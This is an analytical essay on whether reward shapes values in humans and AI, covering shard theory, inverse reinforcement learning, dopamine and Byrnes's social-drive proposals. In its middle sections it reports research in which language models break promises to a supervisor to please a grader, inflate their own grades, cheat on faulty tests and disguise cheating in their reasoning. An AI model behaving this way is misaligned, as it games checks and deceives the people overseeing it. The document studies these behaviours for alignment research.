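The opposite case is a person who arranges life around pleasure. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that many do so weakly. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Shard theory can explain the pleasure-seeker as someone who often thought about how good things would feel when reward arrived. But if the theory can explain both this person and the one who refuses heroin by appealing to past experiences that nobody recorded, it predicts neither. The theory would have better support if experiments showed that what people attend to while they enjoy something changes what they seek later.

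Someone who lives for pleasure may not be aiming at reward. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that the relationship between pleasure and reward is uncertain. If pleasure is reward, then a very pleasant life inside an "experience machine", which simulates whatever its user would enjoy, is highly rewarding. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, such a life may not be. Most pleasure-seekers would presumably decline an electrode that strengthened habits without feeling like anything, because they want the experience and not the signal that trains the brain. The paper adds that people's several learning systems may not share a reward function.

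### Do desires drift back towards reward?

Byrnes agrees that desires are not identical to reward, but he links them to it more closely than shard theory does. In *Reward Function Design*, he explains that an agent with a critic generally judges complex plans by their predicted value, without consulting the reward function. Learning makes predicted value approximate reward, but the two diverge in new situations. On this view, all of a person's desires come from innate rewards. A father who gives up sleep for a sick child is not seeking a reward signal, but he would never have come to care about the child without innate social drives.

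The accounts seem to differ about what happens if a reward stops. Suppose an old friend's company has a predicted value of 1, and then a brain injury removes the innate reward for company. If each meeting corrects a tenth of the error, the predicted value falls to 0.35 after ten meetings and 0.12 after twenty. The friendship could survive more easily under shard theory, because a person who still cares about it can act to protect it, for example by making promises. Following patients who had lost one innate drive would help distinguish the two accounts.

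Another view is that capable planners will come to pursue reward itself. Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task. Only 1% of the training strengthens a habit that helps with just one kind, but all of it could strengthen a habit of working out what brings reward. Turner grants that broad training may strengthen thoughts about reward this way, but replies that it strengthens a liking for the tasks just as much. One commenter on *Shard Theory* thinks the theory is right about very basic reinforcement learners, but wonders whether larger ones that run for longer develop higher-level goals.

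Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested language models for this tendency. In training, an automated grader scores a model's output. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

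They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The trend was similar for coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

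Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Before the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, beliefs about the grader's preferred style shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. Afterwards, they shifted it by 86 points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a system care more about what its grader rewards, and it counts against any claim that such learners rarely do. It does not show that o3 wanted approval for its own sake, because a model that sought approval as a means to something else would behave the same way. It is weaker evidence about people, because a language model can know what a grader is before its first reward, while a baby reaching for juice knows nothing about dopamine.

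Even when a model directly manipulates its reward, it can be unclear whether it is aiming for reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the models' reward was the grade they gave their own answers, and they inflated the grades. A model whose answer deserved 0.6 could get a reward of 1 by grading it 1. The models may have understood this and aimed for reward. But reward would strengthen the tendency to write high grades whether or not the models represented reward.

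### Values from language, and from genes

Reward may have less to do with the content of human values than any of these accounts assume. *Computational anatomy of human values* argues that values are mainly concepts people absorb through language. The cortex would learn what "fair" or "shameful" means largely by prediction, from how other people use the words, and reward would help connect these concepts to behaviour. This could explain why societies with similar innate drives have different values, and why people care about things that have never rewarded them, such as the distant future.

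The main difficulty is that a person can learn a value without adopting it. An anthropologist may fully understand a society's code of honour and have no desire to follow it. Something has to make children care about the values of the people around them, and innate social rewards are a natural candidate.

AI offers a partial parallel. In 2025 Anthropic found that training models on documents that only described reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, changed how much the models later did it. So text can change a learner's dispositions before any reward does. But the training used a very large amount of text, and a language model works by producing likely text, so reading affects its actions much more directly than it affects a person's.

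The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has the opposite worry, that shard theory gives genes too small a role. His evidence is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose political views correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. The standard estimate of heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 40%. The family environment that twins share accounts for another 20%, and the remaining 40% comes from everything else, including measurement error.

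Miller reports heritabilities of about 40% for political values and for the major personality traits. He also cites a meta-analysis of studies with more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. Genetic influence often grows with age. For intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, and one study found that it also rises for helpful behaviour between the ages of 2 and 7. Miller thinks we would expect genetic influence to shrink with age if genes set up a few crude rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

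These figures rule out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and learning machinery, but they do not show that the genome contains the values themselves. Skill at mathematics is also heritable, even though our distant ancestors did not do calculus. Genes could affect political views by changing the strength of innate drives or the way the cortex learns. If one sister finds novelty four times as rewarding as the other, they will seek out different friends and places and learn different things from them. Genetic influence would then grow with age, as each sister gained more control over her surroundings. Changes to innate drives at puberty could add to this.

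Twin studies are also a poor measure of how much culture matters overall, because they only analyse differences between people. If everyone in a society learns that slavery is wrong, that belief adds nothing to those differences. The small effect of family environment is stronger evidence against the narrower idea that children absorb their values mostly from their parents.

### The same reward with different results

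If values are what reward has trained, and not the reward function itself, two learners with the same reward function could end up with different values. Researchers can't rerun a child's upbringing to test this, but they can train the same AI model twice with one thing changed.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, changed the reasoning behind good behaviour. They gave a small OpenAI model programming problems with a faulty test and a prompt encouraging it to cheat by writing code just to pass that test. They then discarded every solution that cheated and trained models on the honest ones, without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheated less, but still more than after ordinary training.

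The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. Of the 146 samples, half mentioned a test and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Turner regards the result as a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. A participant in the same discussion points out that these computations could be either the reasoning that a model writes down or the hidden process that produced the answer. The experiment mainly supports the first reading, because the models learned to reproduce text that included the written reasoning. The second reading matters more for people, who rarely put into words the thoughts that lead to a reward.

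Changing the stated context of a behaviour can also change what a model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the training examples included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

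The same method also reduced a more worrying effect, in which models that learn to write insecure code become malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues added an instruction to the training examples describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The model still learned to write insecure code, but when tested without the instruction, it was much less malicious in other conversations. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less.

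Tan and colleagues trained on fixed examples, without reward. For reinforcement learning, Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In that work, models that learned to hack their rewards also behaved worse in other situations, and instructions of this kind partly prevented the wider bad behavior. In a study parallel to that of Tan and colleagues, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the instructions' effect.

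In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Turner and others kept a flawed score and changed only the instructions. They scored each program by how many of three tests it passed, but one of the tests was wrong. After ordinary training on the best-scoring programs, the model cheated on up to about a third of the problems. In another version, the model wrote programs under an instruction never to cheat, then trained on them as if the instruction had allowed cheating. It then cheated on about a tenth. One reason may be that telling the model never to cheat left fewer cheating programs for training to reinforce, as Turner's argument would suggest.

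A learner's earlier character also matters, though it doesn't always stop reward from teaching bad behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained some copies of a model to follow a set of principles, then rewarded all the copies for violating them. The principled copies still learned the bad behaviour, more slowly in one experiment but eventually about as thoroughly as the others. When they gave harmful answers, they nearly always reasoned that their rules did not apply, whereas the other copies often gave no justification. Some effects of the earlier training survived, including a lower tendency to cheat on tasks unlike those in the later training.

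Prohibitions had a similarly limited effect in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). Telling four models not to cheat delayed and reduced their cheating but did not prevent it. In their reasoning, the models often disguised the cheating as an effort to prevent cheating.

Something similar may happen to an honest person who spends years in a job that pays for lying. They might learn to lie as often as their colleagues, but they would be more likely to have an excuse ready, and perhaps to stay honest at home. Someone who knew only what the job paid for could predict the lies at work, but not who would regret them.

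## Can human values be recovered as a target function?

Three functions are candidates for giving a machine human values: a loss that the cortex reduces, the brain's innate reward function, and a utility function that describes people's choices. A candidate is useful only if data can distinguish it from the others and a machine that pursued it would serve what people care about.

A cortical loss function is hard to identify and would reveal little about human values. The same learning can lower several losses, and networks trained on quite different losses predict recordings from the cortex about equally well. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* concludes that this ambiguity currently prevents researchers from reverse-engineering the brain's objectives. Finding the loss might still help engineers build machines whose perception stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions. But if the cortex mostly learns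 to predict its input, a machine with the same loss would be good at predicting, which is useful for both harmful and helpful goals.

The innate reward function and the utility function relate more closely to what people pursue, so researchers can try to infer them from people's behavior.

### Inferring rewards from choices

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists arrived at very similar mathematics separately. A researcher first describes the situations a person can be in, the available actions and their consequences. The researcher then assumes a rule by which the person turns rewards into choices, and adjusts the reward function until the rule reproduces the observed choices. The usual rule is noisy maximization, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional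 to

e^(Q/σ)

Here Q is the total future reward the person expects from the option, and σ is the noise. The person almost always picks the best option when σ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when σ is very large.

The method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, without anyone having to specify how much travellers dislike hills or traffic. The fitted function improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

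Now consider a person who picks cake over an apple nine times in ten. Under noisy maximization, the odds of 9 to 1 equal e raised to the power of the reward gap divided by σ. If σ is 1, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. But other assumptions fit the same choices:

| Assumed decision process | Reward of cake minus reward of apple | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the better option, σ = 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
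| Favours the better option, σ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 90% |
| Favours the worse option, σ = 1 | −2.2 | 90% |
| Follows a habit and ignores reward | Anything | 90% |

Halving both the noise and the gap is harmless when a machine serves one person, because the units of reward are arbitrary. It matters more if the machine has to weigh one person's cake against another's. The other two rows are more serious, because they differ on whether to bring cake at all. Nobody always favours the worse option, but someone who would gladly be rid of a craving for cake may be favouring it when they buy cake.

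The person's beliefs are also uncertain. Someone who thinks the apple is rotten may choose cake even if they don't like it much. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity about an agent's model of the world. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs if they already know the reward. In Rawat and Rust's example, tennis players are assumed to want to win, so where they choose to serve reveals what they believe about their chances. When someone chooses cake, researchers may know neither the belief nor the reward.

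### Why simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, would eliminate the implausible rows of the table.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The paper supposes that the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function remains possible, because some planner would produce the same behaviour from it, even if only by ignoring the reward. Whatever a machine then does for the person,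 the true reward function might be one under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that. One combines a planner that always produces this behaviour with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.

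A sensible pair has to contain more information, because it specifies which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. If all the details like these took another 50,000 bits, simplicity would count against the sensible pair.

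Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this last step, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair of planner and reward function. They do prove that, assuming a reasonable programming language, simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward in a pair and making the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few bits.

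More varied observations help with a different ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can reveal its reward function up to a constant. But their proof assumes that the agent noisily maximizes reward. An agent with the opposite rewards that favoured its worse options would behave identically to this maximizer in every environment.

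Human values may still be knowable. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

No model of human decision-making will be perfect, so it matters how much a model's errors affect the reward inferred with it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a slightly wrong model can lead to either a slightly wrong reward or a disastrous one.

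Their negative result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the researcher gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible, so it is unbounded if the possible rewards are unbounded. Suppose someone prefers actions near 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, but has an odd weakness for a tiny interval around 1. If the only action a researcher sees falls in that interval, the researcher will infer the opposite preference. The construction requires the person's quirks to coincide exactly with the observations, which is unlikely in practice.

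The positive result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how much the person's actual choice probabilities differ from those the model would predict given the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one.

In the cake example, suppose the true noise is 1 and the true gap is 2.2, but the researcher assumes a noise of 0.9. She will infer a gap of 1.98, which is 0.22 too small. With the true gap, her model would predict cake 92% of the time, while the true rate is 90%, so D is about 0.0025. If the gap must lie between 0 and 2.2, c is 0.09. The bound on the error is then about 0.24, close to the actual error of 0.22.

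The bound requires a single best-fitting reward function and choices that respond to reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task that violates this condition. Moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing a person move up doesn't reveal whether the parameter is low or high. A pure habit also violates the condition, because changing the reward doesn't change the probability of any choice, which makes c zero. A brain that switches between habits, rules and context-dependent values may therefore violate the assumptions, even if each of its decisions looks sensible.

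Nobody can measure D without knowing the true reward. If the researcher assumes a noise of 0.5, the model would predict cake 99% of the time with the true gap of 2.2. But the researcher doesn't know the true gap and fits a gap of 1.1 instead, so the model predicts 90%, exactly as observed. The bound guarantees that models with a smaller D give better rewards, but good predictions don't show that a model has a smaller D.

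Hong and colleagues also tested ten human volunteers, who played a game in which they steered a lunar lander to a pad. The volunteers often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers made their model more like the volunteers, their estimates of the intended landing place became more accurate, without sudden failures. The result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer.

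People are often still finding out what they like, so inferring their values requires another assumption about how they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) assumes that a person's average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero. An observer can then do well by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can guarantee learning how much better one option is than another. For example, someone who eventually always picks cake might prefer it by a little or a lot.

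The observer can learn the sizes of the rewards, up to a constant, if the person remains a noisy maximizer with a known level of noise and the person's own estimates of the rewards become accurate. Occasionally choosing the apple then shows that the gap between the rewards isn't very large. So an observer can use a person's inconsistencies to help infer how strong their preferences are, but only if the observer knows what causes the inconsistencies.

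### Could dopamine recordings break the tie?

Brain recordings might help because a person's thinking contains information that their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and she stays in although Bob is betting with great confidence. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it are different. To use this information, however, an observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, Bob or winning.

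Dopamine looks promising because researchers already have a theory of what it represents. Suppose that it were exactly δ, the reward prediction error in temporal difference learning. Rearranging the formula for δ gives the reward:

r = δ + V(current state) − γV(next state)

A researcher who has recorded δ but doesn't know the predicted values V can assign them any numbers, and each choice gives a different reward function.

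For example, a person in the street can walk to the bakery and eat cake, for a reward of 3, or walk home and eat an apple, for a reward of 2. Let γ be 0.9. Once the person has learned to go to the bakery, the predicted values are 2.7 in the street, 3 at the bakery and 2 at home. Walking home then gives an error of 0.9 × 2 − 2.7 = −0.9, and every other step gives an error of 0. Now suppose that one researcher guesses that all predicted values are 0, and another guesses 10 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere:

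| | True reward | All V = 0 | V = 10 at bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the bakery | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Eating the cake | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Walking home | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Eating the apple | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total, cake | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total, apple | 1.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The researchers disagree about whether eating cake is rewarding at all, but the route to the cake is better by 0.9 in every column. A wrong guess about the bakery adds to the reward for eating there and subtracts the same amount from the reward for arriving, so the two changes cancel.

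Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that changes of this kind, called potential-based shaping, never alter which behaviour is best. They also proved that rescaling is the only other change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment. So if dopamine were exactly δ, a machine could plan well with any of the columns, even though it would not know which rewards the brain had received.

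This would be an improvement on behaviour alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even unlimited observations of a noisy maximizer leave a similar ambiguity, but Rawat and Rust point out that the ambiguity can matter more when only behaviour is observed. One can always fit the choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. A machine with that reward would keep turning left even after the bakery had moved to another street. Recordings would instead link the errors to arriving at the bakery and eating the cake, wherever the bakery was.

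Perfect recordings would also settle the most important disagreement about the person who picks cake nine times in ten, which is whether cake is more rewarding to them than an apple. If unexpected cake produced a larger δ than an unexpected apple, the reward for cake would be larger, even if the person picked cake out of habit.

Recording from birth would not remove the remaining ambiguity. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that different rewards can be indistinguishable throughout learning. For example, one infant might get reward for moving closer to its mother and lose reward for moving away. Another might get no such reward, but be born with a higher predicted value for places near its mother. If the numbers match and the infants have the same experiences, their prediction errors will be identical. They will also be equally likely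 to make each choice, as long as their choices depend only on differences between the predicted values of the options.

Real dopamine is a poorer source than this. Suppose that γ is 1, leaving the bakery gives an error of −1, and returning gives +1. If dopamine neurons signal negative errors at only half strength, perhaps because their firing can't fall below zero, the signals recorded over a round trip add up to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 instead of 0. A machine that maximized the recorded signal would keep walking in and out of the bakery forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures in reinforcement learning to added rewards that likewise don't cancel out.

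The errors also shrink as the person comes to expect the cake, so recordings from different stages of learning can't be combined unless the researcher knows how the predicted values changed. The recovered r also depends on the discount factor γ, which may differ between neurons. The choice of pathway matters too, because some dopamine signals track actions or neutral sounds. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) suggests that learned values fade at different rates in different parts of the striatum, which could explain why dopamine rises before a predictable reward in some regions but not others. And if the retrospective theory of dopamine is right, the formula for r is wrong.

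Dopamine seems to reflect how much a reward matters to the animal, not just its physical size. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) estimated utility functions for two monkeys from their choices between gambles. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger, and their dopamine responses followed the same curves. Recordings might therefore help connect the reward function with the utility function. But this study relied on careful measurements of choices about one kind of reward, which would be much harder to get for friendship or fairness.

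### The proposal to infer the brain's reward functions

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes three ways to find the brain's reward functions. Researchers could trace the circuits that supply dopamine neurons, calculate rewards from recorded prediction errors, or combine inverse reinforcement learning with neural data. The survey suggests that adding neural data to inverse reinforcement learning could make the inferred reward less ambiguous and less dependent on assumptions about rationality.

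Neural data could help recover an animal's reward function only if they can contradict the reward inferred from its behaviour. *NeuRL* (2022) infers a reward function from behaviour, then learns to predict that reward from the firing of neurons. This is useful for decoding new recordings, but if the first step gets the reward wrong, the second learns to decode the wrong reward. According to the survey, studies of this kind have generally not used prediction errors from the dopamine system. A better test would infer rewards separately from choices and from dopamine, then check whether the two agree about choices that neither method had used.

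The survey lists several obstacles: a unique function is difficult to identify, human rewards are complex, and data are lacking on innate rewards and how learned rewards develop from them. It also describes inverse reinforcement learning as limited to small problems and dependent on assumptions that probably don't hold. The Google Maps project suggests that size is becoming less of an obstacle, at least where researchers have a good model of each action's consequences, but the assumptions about how people choose remain a problem at any size.

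Tracing circuits seems the most promising of the three for finding innate drives, because it doesn't require explaining all of a person's choices. The experiments on loneliness in mice identified cells for need and satisfaction by switching them on and off. But tracing circuits would mainly reveal these drives, and even a complete list of them would not be a list of human values. The survey cites a proposal by Sarma and Hay that human values combine drives shared by mammals with human cognition and the products of social and cultural evolution.

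The survey also suggests that the right values for an AI may differ from those of humans. This seems reasonable, but engineers can't learn which drives to leave out by studying the brain. To decide what to copy, they would need some other source of information about what people value.

### Working without a unique answer

Researchers could respond to these difficulties by assuming more about how people make mistakes. They could assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they value, which would exclude the reversed reward functions. They could also model particular biases. Suppose a person eats cake that gives a reward of 3 now but harms their health later. If the person gives later harms 90% of their full weight, the harm must be below 3.3 on the same scale. If the person gives them only 40%, it could be as high as 7.5. A researcher who underestimates the person's impatience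 may therefore also underestimate how much they care about health.

Hong and colleagues cite work showing that a researcher who knows what type of bias a person has can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. They also report that learning people's biases from data, without prior knowledge, has proved difficult. Even a perfect measurement of someone's impatience would not show whether it is a mistake or a real preference for the present.

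Another reply is to ask people what they value. Someone who says they want to eat less cake provides information that their choices lack. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's statements about their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions, and that people are only partly aware of their own biases. In one experiment they describe, some participants heard an argument and then changed their minds about which choice was rational. Talking is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires assumptions too.

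These objections show that a machine shouldn't treat any one answer as final, but the answers are still useful. Relying on them means assuming that people are usually roughly right about what they want, especially after time to think. That assumption is much easier to accept than most assumptions about the planner, and easier to check, since the person can object when a machine has misunderstood.

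A machine could also do without a single function. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, as the preference for the bakery was in all three columns. A machine could keep all the plausible functions, act where they agree and ask the person where they don't. This also suits a person who gives cake more weight at a bakery window than when writing a shopping list, because the machine can ask which preferences to follow. It would still need the assumption that excludes reversed functions, because otherwise every function that favoured an action would be matched by one that opposed it.

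Averaging the functions would be riskier than looking for agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann show how it could lead a machine to manipulate people. Suppose that serving a person's existing values is worth 10, but the machine could instead make the person crave something very easy to supply. If the new craving counts as one of the person's values, which has a 1% chance, satisfying it is worth 2,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The average is 20, so the machine would create the craving. A machine that acted only where the functions agreed would not, because one of them ranks creating the craving below serving the person's existing values.

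## If values grow out of a learning process, must AI training copy that process?

A machine that asks people what they want, instead of inferring a complete function that describes their values, still has to care about the answers. One way to make it care might be to reproduce the process by which people acquire values. The argument is that human values emerge when innate rewards shape a learning brain over a childhood spent among other people, so an AI would have to go through something similar to have human values.

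The inference depends on the unstated premise that no other process could lead to the same values, or to values that are good enough. Knowing how values arose doesn't usually show whether another process would work. A nurse can learn that a patient's faith forbids blood transfusions without having grown up in that faith, and can respect the patient's refusal.

A con artist can learn what people care about as well as a compassionate person can, and use that knowledge to rob them. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* distinguishes understanding another person's feelings from compassion, which adds the motivation to relieve their suffering. An AI might have the understanding without the compassion. So copying the human learning process may matter more for making an AI care about what people value than for teaching it what they value.

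Some researchers think caring needs no special mechanism. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from learning to predict reward, since someone else's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. He thinks being in pain and seeing someone else in pain aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things with something in common, such as tofu and feta. Suppose an onlooker sees a friend's burnt hand and, because of the resemblance, at first predicts a reward of −5 but receives 0. If each such experience halves the error, the prediction shrinks to about −0.16 after five of them, so on Byrnes's view lasting sympathy needs its own reward.

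### Building social drives into an AI

Byrnes's proposal copies the most from the brain. He imagines an AI that learns as the cortex and connected areas do, with a reward function left for programmers to write. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions, drawing on both neuroscience and AI.

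His example of the difficulty is a penalty for lying. A reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects, so the AI is penalized for getting caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of reward from each lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If people catch half of its lies, the average reward for a lie is 1 − 5 = −4, and the AI learns to be honest. If it becomes so skilled that they catch only one in twenty, the average is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the AI learns to lie.

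Many people are honest even when nobody could catch them, and Byrnes thinks their reward function explains why. His proposed social circuit makes a friend's apparent pleasure rewarding, and *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into several streams. One is sympathy reward, which comes from believing that a friend is happy. Another is approval reward, which arises when the friend's feelings are about oneself. The circuit responds to thoughts as well as events, so even imagining a friend's disapproval is unpleasant.

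Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that the human reward function responds to what a person is planning, whether or not anyone else finds out. If a programmer instead pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following them.

Approval reward might also make an AI easier to correct. An AI that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to resist any change to that goal, since the change would make a cure less likely. People judge their own desires partly by what those they admire would think of those desires, so someone who admires open-minded people can welcome a change in what they want.

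In July 2026 Byrnes described how engineers might use these drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He would include both sympathy and approval, because an AI with sympathy alone might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval reward would counter this by making the AI take pride in respecting people's wishes. He would also set the variable that marks others as friend or enemy permanently to "friend", so the AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering or want to pick fights. But the circuit works by briefly simulating what others feel, so an AI with no spite might simulate spiteful people badly.

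Removing enemies would not remove every source of cruelty. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant, sympathy also rewards people for not noticing it. They can look away, persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, or stop thinking of the sufferer as a person. Approval reward leads to honesty, but also to status-seeking and flattery. An extremely capable AI that wanted admiration might alter people's brains so that they adored it. Engineers can't simply delete these side effects, because the rewards that cause them also produce the behaviour engineers want.

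The drives would also operate in very different conditions. A child grows up in a human body, at human speed, among adults who are more powerful than the child. An AI might think much faster than the people training it and eventually have far more power. Engineers would have one advantage over parents, since they could use software that recognizes particular people to choose whose approval the AI cares about. But they would also have to decide what the AI should care about, because an AI whose sympathy responded to anything with a face might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

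The difference in power is probably the most serious. People with unchecked power often behave badly, perhaps because people stay decent only when there is at least a slim chance of getting caught. Byrnes replies that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. He also notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he is driven by pride in being honest and correct, and that such pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power if it formed in the right way. His introspection is weak evidence for this, especially since he has never had that kind of power.

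Byrnes begins his account of the right way with two routes to becoming a proud wine connoisseur. One person takes up wine because admired friends think it impressive. Another loves drinking wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI, because an AI that starts by wanting somebody's approval may learn to get it by deception. He suggests giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Such an AI would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people its conclusions, however unwelcome. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is currently his favourite because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

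The plan also needs sympathy and approval to stay in balance. Byrnes argues that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should work. But that strength may depend on what the AI can do. Suppose an AI scores each plan by its approval plus *s* times the pleasure it causes. Respecting people's wishes scores 5 for pleasure and 3 for approval, while drugging them scores 9 and −4. The AI respects their wishes as long as *s* is below 1.75. If it then invents a drug that scores 1,000 for pleasure, *s* has to be below about 0.007, and sympathy that weak would hardly affect ordinary decisions. Human sympathy presumably levels off because neurons can fire only so fast, and engineers might have to copy this limit too.

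Byrnes's main argument for the approach is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be able to as well. This is a good reason to study human drives, but it doesn't show that an AI must have them. Byrnes himself writes that it would be surprising if the best plan were the one that imitates biology.

### Rewarding the right thoughts first

Shard theory suggests that AI training could copy less of the human learning process. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, engineers may not need to reproduce innate drives. They could arrange training so that an AI first earns reward by acting on the motives they want, and keep it away from shortcuts to reward until those motives are strong. The AI might then protect the motives itself, as a person who cares about their children refuses heroin because addiction could weaken that care.

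This approach is attractive because the reward function doesn't have to be perfect. In the experiment that changed a model's instructions but kept a flawed score for its programs, the model cheated much less.

Byrnes doubts that the good motives would form first. He argues that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how a speaker comes across affects the listener's immediate reaction. Suppose an honest answer and an honest-seeming one are identical in 98 of 100 training cases. Reward in those cases strengthens both the motive to be honest and the motive to seem honest. In the other two, a convincing falsehood earns more reward than an awkward truth, so only the motive to seem honest grows. If engineers then stopped training to preserve what the AI had learned, they might preserve the wrong motive.

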